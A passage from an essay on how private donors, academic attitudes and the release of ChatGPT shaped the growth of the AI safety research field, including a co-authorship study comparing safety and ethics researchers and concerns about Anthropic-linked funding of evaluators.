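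This explains how the field began better than it explains why the field stayed closed. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had the money to bring in many more outsiders, and to some extent it did so by funding Russell's centre at Berkeley and part of the 2015 competition. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* says the foundation wanted academics to feel that applying had been worth their time. The foundation later put a good deal of money into training programmes run by people already in the field.

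Defenders also say that private money made unfashionable work possible. MIRI is the clearest case, though its record is mixed. Donors supported it through years when reviewers would probably have rejected its proposals. In that time it helped define the problem of giving machines the right values, but it also spent years on mathematics that it later abandoned.

A comparison with AI ethics, the field that studies bias, fairness and accountability, suggests that donors are only part of the explanation. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together.

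| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on that subject only | 2,874 | 2,959 |
| Share of collaborations that stay within the field | 73.5% | 68.2% |

Only 609 papers used terms from both AI ethics and AI safety, and 5% of all the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. Although effective altruist donors had never been the main supporters of AI ethics, its researchers were nearly as likely as safety researchers to collaborate within their own field, as specialists in any subject tend to do.

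The comparison probably makes AI safety look more open than it is. Roytburg and Miller counted only conference papers, which leaves out LessWrong and the non-profits whose staff seldom publish anywhere else. One would expect donors to have the most influence there.

Working at a university does not fully free researchers from wealthy sponsors either. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, which introduces the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study, claims that across computer science, the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream publications.

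### Money, results or events?

Academic interest in AI risk began while the field still had little money. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote an article on superhuman machines that drew 26 responses. He replied to them in *The Singularity* around 2012, when MIRI's income was less than $2 million a year. The scientists' open letter of January 2015 also came before Musk's $10 million gift. But it followed a conference that Tallinn had paid for, so a modest private gift helped get scientists to sign, and their signatures then attracted Musk's much larger one.

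The larger gifts did not quickly win over the rest of the profession. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Donors had been spending millions of dollars a year on the field since 2015, so the delay suggests that money alone was not enough to earn academic respect.

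Money persuaded some academics to join in. Saphra and a colleague half-jokingly explained why their fellow language researchers had taken up interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Useful results helped too, especially with companies, which adopted learning from human feedback. Logical induction, by contrast, mainly impressed specialists.

The biggest change followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Campos and Schiff date the movement's rise from niche to mainstream to the popularity of such systems. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in deep learning, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Governments started their first large AI safety programmes the same year. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers,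 have risen about twentyfold in three years.

Donors had funded people whom governments could then hire or consult, though they had not caused this shift alone. Christiano, for example, advised Open Philanthropy and founded a non-profit for alignment research before he became head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards. Machine ethicists had years of public funding and an obvious interest in chatbots that give moral advice, yet governments did not build comparable programmes around their field. Officials wanted people who could test powerful models for dangerous abilities, and machine ethics had mostly studied what a robot should do in a dilemma.

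Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the field raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action. Neither Thiel nor Open Philanthropy needed mass support to keep giving, so the field could grow for years without it. An organisation that depends on thousands of small donations has to keep explaining itself to the public.

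If Anthropic's employees become the main donors to groups that assess AI companies, those groups may find it harder to convince officials and the public that they are still willing to criticise Anthropic. Some effective altruists compare this to a drug company paying the institute that tests its drugs, which is a problem even if the drugs work and the scientists are honest. One of them has proposed testing this by seeing whether organisations that call for binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than the rest of the field over the next five years.
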